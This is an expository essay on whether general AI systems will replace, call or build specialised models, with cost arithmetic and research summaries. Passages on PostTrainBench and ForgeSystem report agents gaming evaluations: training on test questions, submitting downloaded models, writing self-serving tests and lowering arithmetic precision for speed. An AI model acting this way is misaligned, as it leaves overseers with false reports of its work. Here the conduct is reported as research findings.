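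A combined system saves network capacity because it needs the skills its services share only once. Suppose, for illustration, that ten services each need 8 units of capacity for shared skills, such as reading and working out what a customer wants, and 2 units for their own subject. Ten separate systems need 100 units in total. One combined system needs 8 units for the shared skills and 2 for each subject, which makes 28. It should be much cheaper to train, and better reading would improve all ten services.

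The combined system costs nearly three times as much to run if the whole network is active, using 28 units for each task where a separate service uses 10. A mixture of experts could reduce this cost by activating only the relevant parts. Without this or a similar method, unifying the services saves money on training but makes every task more expensive, and over billions of tasks the added expense may exceed the savings.

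The saving also depends on how much the tasks have in common. Legal research, customer support and report writing all require good command of language and broad knowledge of the world, while searching through millions of chess positions requires neither. Ngo's argument therefore gives good reason to expect many language-based services to merge, but little reason to expect a chess engine or a fluid simulator to merge with them.

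Ngo also doubted that services could divide up all the work. Writing the critique required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which Ngo had formed from conversations, reading and wide background knowledge, and which kept changing during the writing. It is hard to see how one service could hold that understanding and pass it to another that writes essays. The difficulty is much smaller with a chess engine, because a single line of text can describe everything it needs about a position. Ngo was objecting to designs in which people must specify, or at least understand, what each module does, not to modular AGI in general. Ngo argued that systems that learn their own internal structure will outcompete such designs.

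### Skills that AIs can copy

Economists usually explain specialisation by the limits of individuals. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who worked on the patchwork hypothesis with Tomašev and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to AI. In a tweet that *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* quotes, Krier says that people who expect one genius model to do everything overlook that "inference costs and context windows are finite". Every answer uses computing power, and no model can consider everything relevant to every job at once. He adds that most innovations come from cooperation and competition, and that most of the value of AI will come from products that adapt models to particular users. In another tweet, which the blog New Savanna reproduced as *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025), he predicts many specialised systems and models of various sizes, "because that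 is what is economically viable".

The LessWrong essay replies that this argument mistakes a workaround for human limits for a law of intelligence. People collaborate because nobody has the memory or the lifespan to learn everything, and because teaching is slow and loses a lot. Someone who is using their brain for law can't use it for medicine at the same time. AIs may not have these limits. If one of them masters protein folding or contract law, it could pass on the relevant weights, the numbers in which a network stores what it has learned, "like copying a file". Making good products is also a skill that a general system can learn. The essay therefore argues that economists should ask why AIs would stay separate enough to need trade at all. It says the parts of a universal intelligence wouldn't trade with each other, just as the two halves of a brain don't.

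The essay cites as evidence that the same few frontier models are the best at virtually all the tasks AI can do well. Their developers train them on the whole internet and quickly absorb one another's innovations, so training many different AIs makes little economic sense. A footnote makes an exception for Go. Chess is another exception. Board games are a small part of what AI does, but they matter here because a general system would be likely to call a specialist to play them.

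The essay's argument about learning is sound, but copying a skill doesn't reduce the computing power needed to use it. Every copy of a large model still does arithmetic far less efficiently than a calculator. This was half of Krier's point, and the essay doesn't adequately answer it. Computing power is also rivalrous in the same way the essay says human brains are.

Krier's other point, about context, led to a long exchange in the comments. One commenter argued that even a very powerful AGI needs the relevant background for each job, and that supplying it amounts to making a specialised AI. The essay's author replied that people differ so much because their context is a lifetime of experience, which they can hardly share, whereas two instances of Claude can share theirs far more quickly and accurately. Another commenter doubted this, because pasting one model's context into another eventually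 fills the receiving window. Putting the knowledge into the weights instead might cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

The author expected progress in continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, to solve the forgetting problem. Until then, a summary would usually be enough. Most people become competent at a new job within six months to three years, and much of what they learn is general professional skill that an AI would already have. The rest is mainly who the colleagues and customers are and what they want. The commenter still expected important new contexts to appear at least as fast as models gained the capacity to learn them, so one model could learn any job quickly but no model would know every job at once.

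The author also distinguished the context that identifies which job someone wants done from the experience needed to do it. Any system needs the first, but a single system could hold the experience for both jobs and switch between them. A commenter replied that there is a third kind of context, private information that other instances don't have, such as a company's internal documents. This is probably the best reason to expect many separate instances, because companies will have good grounds for keeping such information separate however large context windows become. But an instance that has read a company's documents is still a general model, so the objection supports expecting many copies with different information and adds little to the case for chess engines or protein models.

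Continual learning could even make copying skills harder. Another commenter pointed out that if each instance keeps updating its own weights, the instances drift apart, and a skill learned by one may no longer work in another. The only reliable method might then be to clone the whole system. Skills stored as text in a very long context could have a similar problem, since the notes might depend on other things the instance had learned. The commenter still agreed that AIs would probably share skills much better than people do.

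A further objection was based on a comparison between skills and software. Programmers don't copy functions from every useful library into their own projects, because "integration is expensive, and supply chain risk is real". An AI that took in weights from elsewhere would have to make them work with its own and make sure they didn't carry errors or goals it would reject. Calling an outside specialist also involves trust, but the caller receives only an answer, which it can check or ignore, whereas imported weights become part of the system itself. The supply-chain objection therefore favours calling a specialist over absorbing it when the skill's origin is doubtful. A developer could avoid the risk by training the skill from scratch, but would lose the instant copying that made absorption look so cheap.

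### What it takes to match every specialist

The quality claim has some mathematical support. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a theorem about excess loss, which is how much worse a model's predictions are than those of an ideal predictor. Excess loss can't be negative, so its average across tasks is zero only if it is zero on every task. A generalist with no excess loss on an even mixture of tasks therefore predicts as well as every specialist on that specialist's own task. A specialist has no such guarantee outside its own field. For example, a model that only has to predict parking charges may be able to treat cars and vans alike, but it will then make avoidable mistakes about fuel consumption.

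Liao and colleagues reached the opposite result, that a single model has to compromise between tasks, because they assumed a model that couldn't behave differently on each. The new theorem assumes a generalist that preserves every distinction any of its tasks requires. Real models only come close to this, which weakens the guarantee. An average excess of 0.01 over 100 tasks could be 0.01 on each task, or 1 on a single task and 0 on the other 99, so a model that excels at almost everything could still be poor at Go. The theorem also doesn't cover how large the generalist has to be or what it costs to run.

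The LessWrong essay appeals to a more abstract result, that one can merge many intelligences into a single one that is almost as good as each of them at any task. It mentions Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that combines every possible computer program and that no real machine can carry out. A finite version could average the predictions of 1,000 programs that predict the next item in a sequence, giving more weight to the programs that have done well so far. If we measure errors in bits (giving the true outcome a probability of one half counts as one bit), the combination's total error exceeds that of the best single program by less than 10 bits, however long the sequence is.

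That is a very small penalty for not knowing in advance which program is best. But the combination has to run all 1,000 programs for each prediction, so if they are equally expensive, it costs 1,000 times as much as running the right one alone. The quality claim is therefore true in this example, but the cost claim is badly wrong. An obvious way to save money is to work out which program suits the sequence and run only that one, which is very close to calling a specialist.

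### The price of doing everything

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, written when GPT-3 was a leading general model, proposed testing the cost claim directly by comparing the cost of developing and using one general system with that of a suite of narrow systems that do the same tasks equally well. Society will tend to adopt whichever is cheaper. For GPT-3, the post suggested comparing its cost with the total cost of producing the best specialised language systems. But those systems were sometimes better than GPT-3 and might have cost more for that reason, so a fair comparison would need specialised systems that performed at GPT-3's level.

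The post also took convenience into account. A developer using separate systems has to learn a different interface for each, while GPT-3 takes instructions in ordinary language. It can also attempt tasks for which nobody has built a narrow system. This saves a human developer real effort. It would save an AGI less, because an AGI could read a specialist's documentation in seconds, though choosing and checking the specialist would still take some work.

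The test works well for a buyer who must choose one or the other, but an AGI can combine them. Suppose a general system costs $100 million to develop and covers 100 tasks, while 100 equally good specialists would cost $2 million each. The general system is the better buy, at half the total price. Now suppose one of the tasks comes up a billion times a year, and costs a cent each time on the general system but a tenth of a cent on a specialist. Building that one specialist for $2 million saves $9 million a year. The other 99 tasks may be too rare to justify building specialists, and for those the general system has a large advantage because its owner has already paid for it.

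The post responded to Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, who had given reasons on a podcast for expecting AI to stay specialised. He said that it was often easier to build two systems that each did one task well than one system that did both, as researchers had found with Atari games, and that organisms and economies tend to specialise more as they grow. In the comments, Garfinkel added some considerations on the other side.

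Scarce data is one reason to build general systems. If there were a trillion Shakespearean sonnets, the best way to build a sonnet writer might be to train a model only on them. There are only 154, so it makes sense to train the model on a wide range of English first and then fine-tune it on the sonnets. Another commenter mentioned translation research in which training on many languages helped with those that had few examples. Garfinkel noted, however, that developers could use a general system in training and still deploy a narrow one. Scarce data is therefore a stronger reason to build general systems than to use them for every task.

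Generality also helps when nobody knows which tasks will come up. If building, finding or switching between narrow systems is slow or expensive, a system that can handle almost anything may be cheaper even if it is less efficient at each job. Separate systems also have to coordinate, just as three people cooking a meal together must decide who does what and keep track of one another's progress. This can take more effort than dividing the work saves.

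Garfinkel expected supporters of AI services to reply that automated research would eventually become very good at producing new systems on demand and coordinating them, but was unsure whether this reply was convincing in the long run. If correct, it would weaken the arguments from unpredictable tasks and coordination, since a missing specialist would no longer mean a long delay.

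## The view that general systems will produce specialists when demand is large enough

A general system could also build its own specialised systems. This is close to the reply that Garfinkel expected from supporters of AI services. Developers would train one broad model, because broad training is the cheapest way to acquire most skills, and that model would do most jobs directly. When a job came up often enough, the general system would build a cheaper specialist to do it. An AGI might then use thousands of specialists or hardly any, depending on how much work of each kind there was.

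### General training, specialised use

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, reached this position in 2023 by revising Drexler's model. Barnett thought Drexler's 2019 report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for every task in the economy, using as little computation as each task allowed. Training separate models can make sense while training budgets are tiny, but it is extremely wasteful once adequate performance takes about 10^25 arithmetic operations. The report, published shortly before GPT-2, left out foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

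Barnett illustrated the difference with invented figures. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task from scratch. Alternatively, a developer can spend $999 billion once on a general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task. For a single task, the two methods cost the same. For ten tasks, starting from scratch costs $10 trillion, while the general model and its adaptations cost $1.009 trillion. Barnett concluded that many tasks would be automated at once, because every task after the first would be cheap, and that only a few firms would be able to afford the leading general models. How sudden this would be was debatable, since GPT models had become more general gradually, from one version to the next.

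In this example, adapting a model costs a thousandth as much as training one from scratch. Experiments by Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, suggest that the real figure can be that low. They trained chess models on records of games but gave them no training signal on replies to check. When they restored the signal, the most advanced models reached a set level of skill with at most 0.10% to 0.78% of the data a new model of the same size needed, or 3.1% to 7.5% counting the warm-up steps before the restored examples. The share fell as the models got better at the rest of chess. A much larger 7-billion-parameter model learned a withheld programming language in the same way.

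These shares are of data, not money, and the missing skills were closely related to what the models already knew. Marosi and Antal also scrambled the labels of the moves to make an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty. The same models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn this rule as to learn the real one. A general model is therefore a better starting point for skills that resemble its training than for, say, a company's private coding scheme.

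The experiments also suggest that a specialist may have little skill to add. A chess model with no training on replies to check ranked the move actually played first among the legal replies in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. It put about half its probability on moves that ignored the check, but this was quick to correct. If broad training supplies most of a skill, the main reason to specialise is price.

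Barnett gave the same reason. General models cost more to run, so after fine-tuning one for a task, its owner will want to compress it as far as acceptable performance allows, which depends on the task. A translator can probably work well with much less computation than a chief executive, whose job may benefit from more breadth than any person has. Compression also matters more for translation because a service may handle billions of sentences, while a company makes relatively few decisions at the top, and a bad one can cost far more than the computing power used to make it.

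Drexler's own revision of the report, also from 2023, reached a similar conclusion. Language models had weakened the earlier argument that putting many skills into one system would be too complicated, though Drexler did not think they had done so decisively. Drexler now argued that generality makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt a general model to a role through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a prompt, and get better, cheaper or more reliable work. Some of these methods, such as prompting, don't require a specialised system.

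### How a general system makes a specialist

A general system can make a specialist by fine-tuning a model, by distilling one, or by writing ordinary software.

In fine-tuning, the builder collects examples of a task, each with an input and the desired output. Training then adjusts an existing model's weights to make those outputs more likely. Often the builder freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of additional ones, which needs much less memory.

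Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, used it to build a system that reads reports of head scans and records whether any bleeding is recent, old or a mixture. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o label 2,000 real reports, then fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, a smaller model that anyone can download, on those labels. On 100 test reports from one institution, the student scored 0.845 on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, nearly matching the teacher's 0.850. Gemma had scored 0.667 before fine-tuning.

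The student also reproduced the teacher's weaknesses. Both did badly on old bleeds, scoring 0.46 and 0.48. Distillation of this kind makes a skill cheaper without improving it. Specialists distilled from the same general model may therefore share its mistakes.

Mansuri and colleagues also tested whether the general model's output could replace real reports as training data. GPT-4o wrote 2,000 artificial reports based on real examples, and the researchers trained Gemma on them. The resulting models scored 0.645 and 0.635, slightly worse than Gemma with no extra training. Other ways of generating the data might work better, but a general system that can write training data on any subject may still need records that someone else holds to build a good specialist.

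Ordinary software suits tasks whose rules someone can state exactly. The chess engines that coding agents wrote for a few dollars each are an example. Such a program can run without a neural network, so each use can cost almost nothing.

General models can now do most of this work themselves. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a small base model (one that has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions), a test to improve on, and ten hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. The agents had to find their own data and write the training code. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 raised a model's score on a programming test from 0% to 37.3%. It started with about 200,000 examples, found that training would take too long, and cut the number to 20,000. The run cost $4.62 in model fees, plus $23 to $28 for the chip at the paper's assumed rental prices.

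The best agent averaged 23.2% across all the tests, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the base models' developers had trained to follow instructions. But agents sometimes won on narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, where Google's own version scored 67%. Google had thousands of hours of chip time for such work, but it was building a model for general use, while the agent was training it for one test. The production of specialists depends on this kind of gain. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a finished model they had downloaded, so the owner of a general system has to check the specialists that system builds.

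Agents have since improved. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), a study of 1,338 runs, found that leading agents reliably completed the whole process and improved on the base model in every test. A smaller system can also be trained to build specialists. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes an open model with 35 billion parameters, fine-tuned on records of other models doing this work. That model scored 29.95 on PostTrainBench, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.80. A general system might therefore delegate the work of building specialists too, as Drexler expected.

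A specialist also needs maintenance, because its users' requests change and its mistakes come to light. Retraining it on the cases it got wrong can damage what it already does well. In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) simulated this maintenance with increasingly noisy records of a model's use, and found that simple retraining lowered performance by up to 43 points. Their agent, run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, mixes old examples with the corrections and rejects any update that makes more than two previously correct answers wrong. It maintained or improved performance in all seven scenarios. The same agent can build a specialist from a plain description of a task, with training that takes between two and thirty minutes. The researchers work for Fastino Labs, which has a commercial interest in small models, and the records were synthetic. Still, the results suggest that a general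 system could take over much of the work of maintaining specialists as well as building them.

### The break-even volume

The break-even volume is the number of tasks at which the savings from a specialist repay the cost of building it:

break-even volume = building cost ÷ saving per task

The saving per task is the full cost of using the general system minus the full cost of using the specialist. Suppose the general system costs $0.16 per task, the specialist costs $0.01, and building the specialist costs $15,000. Using the specialist saves $0.15 per task, so it breaks even after 100,000 tasks.

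Maintenance raises the number of tasks needed to repay the building cost. At 20,000 tasks a month, the specialist saves $3,000 a month. If maintenance costs $1,000 a month, $2,000 is left to repay the building cost, which takes 7.5 months, or 150,000 tasks.

Now suppose the general system's price falls to $0.06 as soon as the specialist is ready. The saving drops to $0.05 per task, or $1,000 a month, which covers only the upkeep, so the owner never recovers the $15,000. If the price falls after four months, the owner has already recovered $8,000 and loses the other $7,000.

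A gradual decline can be just as damaging. Suppose the saving starts at $0.15 and shrinks steadily by a factor of four each year, in line with Genewein and colleagues' estimate of the fall in computing costs. After about nine and a half months, the specialist no longer covers its upkeep and has recovered only about $7,800 of the $15,000. With 100,000 tasks a month, it would recover the full amount in just over a month. A specialist therefore needs more volume early in its life when prices fall faster.

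Falling prices also make specialists cheaper to build. If the building cost and the saving per task both fall by three quarters, the break-even volume is still 100,000 tasks. But the owner pays for the specialist up front, and the saving on each task shrinks if prices fall afterwards. Some building costs, such as staff time, may not fall at all.

The number of reports the head-scan system must read to recover its building cost depends heavily on which costs are included. Mansuri and colleagues put that cost at about $6, made up of $4.88 for GPT-4o's labels and $1.17 for one training run. Reading a report costs $0.0024 with GPT-4o and $0.00016 with the specialist. At that saving, the specialist recovers its building cost after about 2,700 reports, or 900 a year over three years. Including all 20 of the study's training runs raises the figure to about 10,500 a year.

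Even the higher figure leaves out the cost of staff time. Radiologists labelled 200 reports by hand so that the researchers could choose and test the models. If that took $1,000 of their time, which is a guess, it would add about 450,000 reports to the break-even volume. The running cost also assumes that the hospital has other work for its $8,000 graphics card. At 900 reports a year, the specialist would use the card for 12 minutes a year and save about $2. If the hospital bought the card for this job alone, it would have to process more than three million reports to recover the price. A hospital could still want the specialist because it keeps patients' records on site and changes only when the hospital changes it.

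*TRACER* (2026) gives a similar calculation for a component trained to decide how much of each tool's output an agent should keep in its context window. Training it cost $2,800. It saves an estimated 39,000 tokens per session, worth about $0.117 at $3 per million tokens. At 1,000 sessions a day, the component would pay for itself in 24 days, or in 42 days if the price fell to $1.70 per million tokens. Both payback times are optimistic because the calculation excludes maintenance, integration, server costs and several other expenses.

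Some savings are so large that these omissions hardly matter. *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) compares a small model for one specialised domain with GPT-4o at about 10,000 queries a day. The small model would cost $8,400 a year to run, and GPT-4o would cost $2.19 million, or about $0.60 per query. The savings of almost $6,000 a day would cover the $15,000 cost of building the small model in three days. Larger models wrote the small model's training data, so artificial data doesn't always fail as it did with the head scans.

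But much of that saving comes from using a small model, which could also be a general one. *Delegent* (2026) describes a system in which a leading general model passes easy parts of a job to a small general one, with no extra training. On a set of software tasks, this cut the total cost to 38% of its previous level, and the system solved just as many tasks. A builder should therefore compare a proposed specialist with the cheapest general model that can do the job, rather than with the best one. If a small general model could do the $0.16 task for $0.06, it would remove the case for building the $15,000 specialist, just as a fall in price would.

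### ForgeSystem

*ForgeSystem* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the fullest attempt to turn this view into a working process. AI agents design, write and test software for one specific demand, which the researchers call forging. Most of the researchers work for ModelBest, a Beijing AI company that stands to benefit if the approach succeeds.

A forge is worth starting when its expected benefit exceeds its expected total cost. The benefit is what the new software saves while the demand lasts, compared with whatever would otherwise have done the job. The cost includes construction, testing, human help and maintenance. This is the break-even rule with uncertainty added, since nobody knows how good the software will be until it exists. Suppose a forge costs $20,000 and would save $50,000 if it worked. With a 60% chance of success, the expected benefit is $30,000 and the forge is worth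 trying. With a 30% chance, the expected benefit is $15,000, which is less than the cost.

A scheduler decides what to build. It searches for news of software, models and hardware that might change the benefit of a forge, and estimates the cost from an archive of earlier forges. It also chooses whether to start from scratch, from outside software or from something in the archive. General-purpose software handles the demand until the new version passes its tests, and then a router switches to the new version. The agents that write the software can't relax those tests. If a forged version already exists, the scheduler approves another attempt only if the expected improvement over that version justifies the cost of the attempt.

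This is a sensible design, but He and colleagues tested the software, not the scheduler's judgement. They do not report whether the scheduler predicted costs and benefits correctly. For now, ForgeSystem is better evidence that agents can build specialised software than that they can judge when to build it.

He and colleagues applied the process to three kinds of software for running AI models. One kind, the training framework, manages the training of a model across many chips. In seven combinations of model and hardware, the forged frameworks used the chips 4.7% to 33.2% more efficiently than established ones. The gain was only 5% to 9% for conventional models on Nvidia's H100, for which the established software is mature. The gains in both tests on Huawei's Ascend chips were among the largest.

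A decoding megakernel is a single program that carries out all the steps a chip needs to generate a token. Ordinary software launches hundreds of small programs instead and loses time between them. In *ForgeMegakernel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built megakernels that were on average 1.21 times as fast as SGLang, a widely used engine for running language models, across 13 configurations. The speedup fell to 1.11 times when the megakernels ran inside SGLang as part of a complete service.

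The third kind is the individual kernel, a small program for one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. The forged versions matched or beat experts' hand-tuned libraries in 18 of 22 configurations, came within 1% in three more, and were 1.3% slower in the last. The average gain was only 1.6%, and even this may be an overestimate, because *ForgeKernel* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reported the best run for each configuration. Repeated attempts helped, and one kernel that had started level with the experts' version was about 15% faster after two more rounds.

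Dollar costs have been published only for the megakernels. Running the agents cost $77 to $414, with a median of $177 for about 15 hours of work. Rank and colleagues estimate that renting an H100 costs $2.50 to $3 an hour. A program that generates text 1.11 times as fast does the same work in 10% less time, which saves 25 to 30 cents an hour. The savings on one chip in constant use would cover the $177 in 25 to 30 days, and the savings on a hundred chips would cover it in six or seven hours. That much use is very little for a large AI service, but a company that uses a model for an hour a day would need about two years to recover the cost, which is too long.

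Each megakernel also works with only one model, a fixed number of simultaneous requests and a maximum length of text. A service that moves to a new model therefore needs new megakernels. Li and colleagues used four to cover different text lengths for a single model handling one request at a time. They tested them only on H100 chips and with models of up to 13 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading ones.

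The bills also exclude the researchers' work in designing the process. Li and colleagues wrote a sequence of ten milestones setting out the structure of a fast megakernel for the agents, and an independent set of tests. Without the milestones, an agent using Claude Opus 5 produced five working megakernels, all slower than SGLang. When agents wrote their own tests, the megakernels passed them but reduced the language models' accuracy by up to five percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems. Similarly, He and colleagues found that without their controls, an agent building a training framework lowered the precision of its arithmetic to gain speed.

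For individual kernels, general agents need less help. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 a goal and 24 hours, with no special process and no existing kernel to work from. It wrote one kernel that was 83% faster than the experts' version and another that was 23% faster. ForgeKernel then improved these by a further 9.5% and 5%. Most of the gain came from the general model alone, so elaborate production systems may matter less as general models improve.

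He and his colleagues acknowledge several limits. Forging has little value where general-purpose software is already good enough. Cheaper models don't make the whole process proportionately cheaper, because experiments, testing and human help may still cost a lot, particularly where there is no reliable way to judge the result. The archive may not keep making later forges better. Results are unusually easy to judge in all three of their applications, because a computer can measure speed precisely and compare the output with a trusted reference.

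ForgeSystem makes megakernels, which are specialised software that lets a general language model produce the same kind of answers at lower cost. A megakernel contains no knowledge of law or medicine, and the model doesn't call it as it would call Stockfish. ForgeSystem supports the claim that agents will build specialised systems wherever demand is large enough. But lowering the running cost of general models also reduces the saving from a specialised translator or report reader, and so raises the volume of work needed to justify building one.

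## When a single call pays

Once a specialist exists, the cost of building it shouldn't affect whether to use it for the next task. An owner who spent $15,000 on a specialist last month shouldn't use it today if the general system can do the job for less, and most people who call Stockfish paid nothing towards building it. A general system with a task to do only has to compare the cost of doing the work itself with the cost of calling the specialist.

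### The rule and some worked examples

If the general system does the task itself, its owner can expect the value of a success times the chance of one, minus the system's own running cost. If it calls a specialist, the owner can expect the same value times the specialist's chance of success, minus the specialist's price and the handling cost, which is what the caller spends on choosing, briefing and checking the specialist. The call pays when it leaves the owner better off, and that happens when

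(gain in success probability × value of success) + (own cost − specialist's price) > handling cost

The value of success is how much more money a right answer is worth than a wrong one, counting any damage the wrong answer does.

In an invented example, a task costs the general system $0.20 and an equally accurate specialist charges $0.002, a hundredth as much. Calling the specialist saves $0.198 before handling costs. The call still saves $0.148 if handling costs $0.05, but it loses $0.052 if handling costs $0.25, so in that case the general system should do the task itself.

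Now suppose a success is worth $100, and the specialist succeeds 99% of the time against the general system's 95%. The four extra percentage points are worth $4 per task, so the call pays at either handling cost, even if the specialist charges $3. A small shortfall in accuracy matters just as much. If the specialist is one percentage point less accurate than the general system and the handling cost is $0.05, the call stops paying once a success is worth more than $14.80.

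Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, use an equivalent rule. They add up the cost of running a model, the price of an error times the chance of one, and the price of delay times the time taken, then choose the system with the lowest total. They show how to estimate the price of an error, using medical diagnosis as an example. About one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a malpractice suit, a suit costs about $500,000, and two thirds of suits involve a genuine error. If one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, 100,000 diagnoses contain 1,000 errors, which cost about $333,000 in payouts, or $333 each. Each percentage point of accuracy is then worth $3.33 per diagnosis, almost 17 times the general system's running cost in the example. This estimate is too low because nearly all misdiagnosed patients never sue, on these figures, and it leaves out the harm to them.

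Zellinger and Thomson conclude that anyone automating serious human work should usually pay for the most capable model available. The same reasoning supports having a general system call a specialist only when the specialist is more accurate than the system itself, whatever the specialist's price.

If a call adds thirty seconds, the delay costs nothing in a job that runs overnight, but it costs $0.50 if someone who earns $60 an hour is waiting, which is more than twice the saving in the example. A call can also save time, as when a chess engine answers in two seconds and the general system would have taken five minutes.

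Delay can outweigh the money saved. In *Delegent*, where a leading model passes easy work to a small general one, the average cost of a hard software task fell from $2.11 to $0.81, but the median time rose from 25 minutes to 38. Saving $1.30 for 13 extra minutes pays only if the owner values the time at less than about $6 an hour. The arrangement therefore suits work nobody is waiting for, but not work that leaves a programmer idle.

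### Letting the specialist try first

The general system can let the specialist attempt every task, check each answer, and do the task itself only when the answer fails, so it doesn't have to choose in advance. At the same invented prices, if a check costs $0.03 and 80% of answers pass, the attempt and the check cost $0.032 per task. The one task in five that fails costs a further $0.20, which adds an average of $0.04 per task. The expected cost is therefore $0.072 per task, compared with $0.20 if the general system does everything.

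This can save money even with a poor specialist, as long as the attempt and the check together cost less than the general system's own cost times the share of the specialist's answers that pass. Here the attempt and the check cost $0.032, which is 16% of the general system's $0.20, so the arrangement would still save a little if the specialist failed five times out of six.

But the calculation assumes that the check is always right. If the check rejects a good answer, the general system wastes $0.20 redoing it. If it passes a bad one, the owner bears the full cost of the mistake. Suppose that on 2% of all tasks, the check passes a wrong answer where the general system would have been right. The owner still saves $0.128 per task but loses an average of 2% of the value of a success, so the arrangement loses money once a success is worth more than $6.40.

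Zellinger and Thomson tested arrangements like this, known as cascades, on hard mathematics questions. A cheaper general model answered first and estimated the probability that it was right. If the estimate was too low, the question went to Qwen3 235B, a stronger but slower reasoning model. When delay cost nothing, sending every question straight to the stronger model was usually better once an error cost more than $0.10. When delay cost $0.50 a minute, that threshold rose to $10, because the cheaper models answered much faster.

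Llama 3.1 405B was an exception. On its own it did worse than Llama 3.3 70B, another of the cheaper models, but it was better at detecting its own mistakes. A cascade that started with it beat the stronger model alone in most of the scenarios, including some in which an error cost $10,000. This result needs some caution because Llama 3.1 405B also graded all the models' answers, although it had the correct ones for comparison. Still, it suggests that the first system in a cascade needs a good way to detect failure more than it needs high accuracy. Some specialised work has an outside check, such as software tests or a program that verifies proofs, which detects failure better than any model's assessment of its own answers.

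The general system may also fail on the tasks it takes over. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) notes that small and large language models tend to make mistakes on the same questions, so passing a hard question to a larger model can mean paying for a second failure. When the earlier models were allowed to decline such questions, costs fell by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, while the rate of unanswered questions rose by 4.1%. A chess engine works so differently from a language model that their mistakes probably overlap less, but a specialist distilled from the general system is likely to share its weaknesses, as the head-scan reader did.

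### Opportunity cost and comparative advantage

When an owner has a limited number of chips, a task costs what those chips could have earned on other work. Suppose the general system needs four minutes on a chip that rents for $3 an hour, or $0.20. If the owner could earn $30 an hour by using the chip for research, the task costs $2, and the specialist's cost rises from $0.002 to $0.02. The saving from calling the specialist rises from $0.198 to $1.98, which covers a handling cost of $0.25 if that cost is a fee or a person's time. If the handling consists of computing on the same chips, its cost also rises tenfold, to $2.50, and the call still doesn't pay.

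Some people argue that specialists will keep a role even if a general system is better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Under this principle, which economists trace to David Ricardo, two parties can gain by dividing work even if one of them is better at all of it. Suppose a lawyer can draft ten contracts or type 100 letters in a day, and an assistant can draft one contract or type 50 letters. The firm gives up five contracts if the lawyer types 50 letters, but only one if the assistant does. The assistant should therefore do the typing, despite being slower, so that the lawyer can draft contracts.

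This works because nobody can turn the assistant's day into another day of the lawyer's, whereas computing power can be moved from one system to another. Suppose a general system can do 100 translations an hour on a chip, and a specialised translator can do 50 of the same quality. The owner can replace the translator with another copy of the general system and get twice as many translations. If the translator could do 150 an hour, the owner would keep it. A specialist that shares hardware with the general system therefore has to deliver more per unit of computing power, after allowing for quality. A general system could give better answers than every specialist and still use far more computing power per answer, so being better at everything isn't enough to show that it should replace them.

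Comparative advantage does apply to hardware that can't run the general system. *Delegent* saved nearly as much with a 2-billion-parameter helper, small enough to run on a laptop, as with a much larger one. A laptop can't run a leading model, so its spare computing power, like the assistant's day, can't be used by the more capable party. That helper was a small general model, but a specialist could run on the same laptop.

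Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, applies similar reasoning to people. In the model, AGI can do all valuable work, but each kind of work uses some of a limited supply of computing power. People can still earn a wage because their labour saves computing power. In the long run, though, their wages can't exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace them.

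Restrepo also explains why people and AGI wouldn't settle into separate occupations. If AGI did some of the essential work and people did the rest, the AGI's part would grow with the supply of computing power, while the human part would stay the same size and limit the growth of the whole economy. AGI would therefore end up doing every kind of essential work, sometimes alongside people. This is consistent with Ricardo, whose original example implies only that at least one of the two trading partners specialises, so a very large partner may still produce everything.

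Restrepo's model doesn't include specialised software, but it extends to that case quite easily. A person adds labour to the economy, whereas a specialist only uses the same chips more efficiently. If the general system needs 1,000 units of computing for a translation and the specialist needs 10, each call frees 990 units, and the call is worth whatever those units can produce elsewhere, less the handling cost. In the model, extra computing power never becomes worthless, however much of it there is, because it can always produce more output. This is a better argument for specialists than comparative advantage, but it applies only to those that save computing power.

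Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, propose a way to score systems on what they deliver for the resources they use. They want collections of small expert models to replace single large ones, and they call their measure task-relevant sufficiency:

task-relevant sufficiency = performance in the domain ÷ (energy used + weight × economic cost)

If we ignore energy and give economic cost a weight of one, a general system that succeeds 95% of the time at $0.20 scores 4.75, while a specialist that succeeds 60% of the time at $0.002 scores 300. But if a success is worth $100, choosing the specialist gives up $35 of expected value to save $0.198. The measure is useful for comparing systems that are already accurate enough, as the word "sufficiency" suggests, but not for deciding how much accuracy is enough. It also leaves out the handling cost.

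### What researchers have measured

Several studies report large savings from handing work to cheaper systems. Most of that work went to general models, so the savings are only indirect evidence about specialists.

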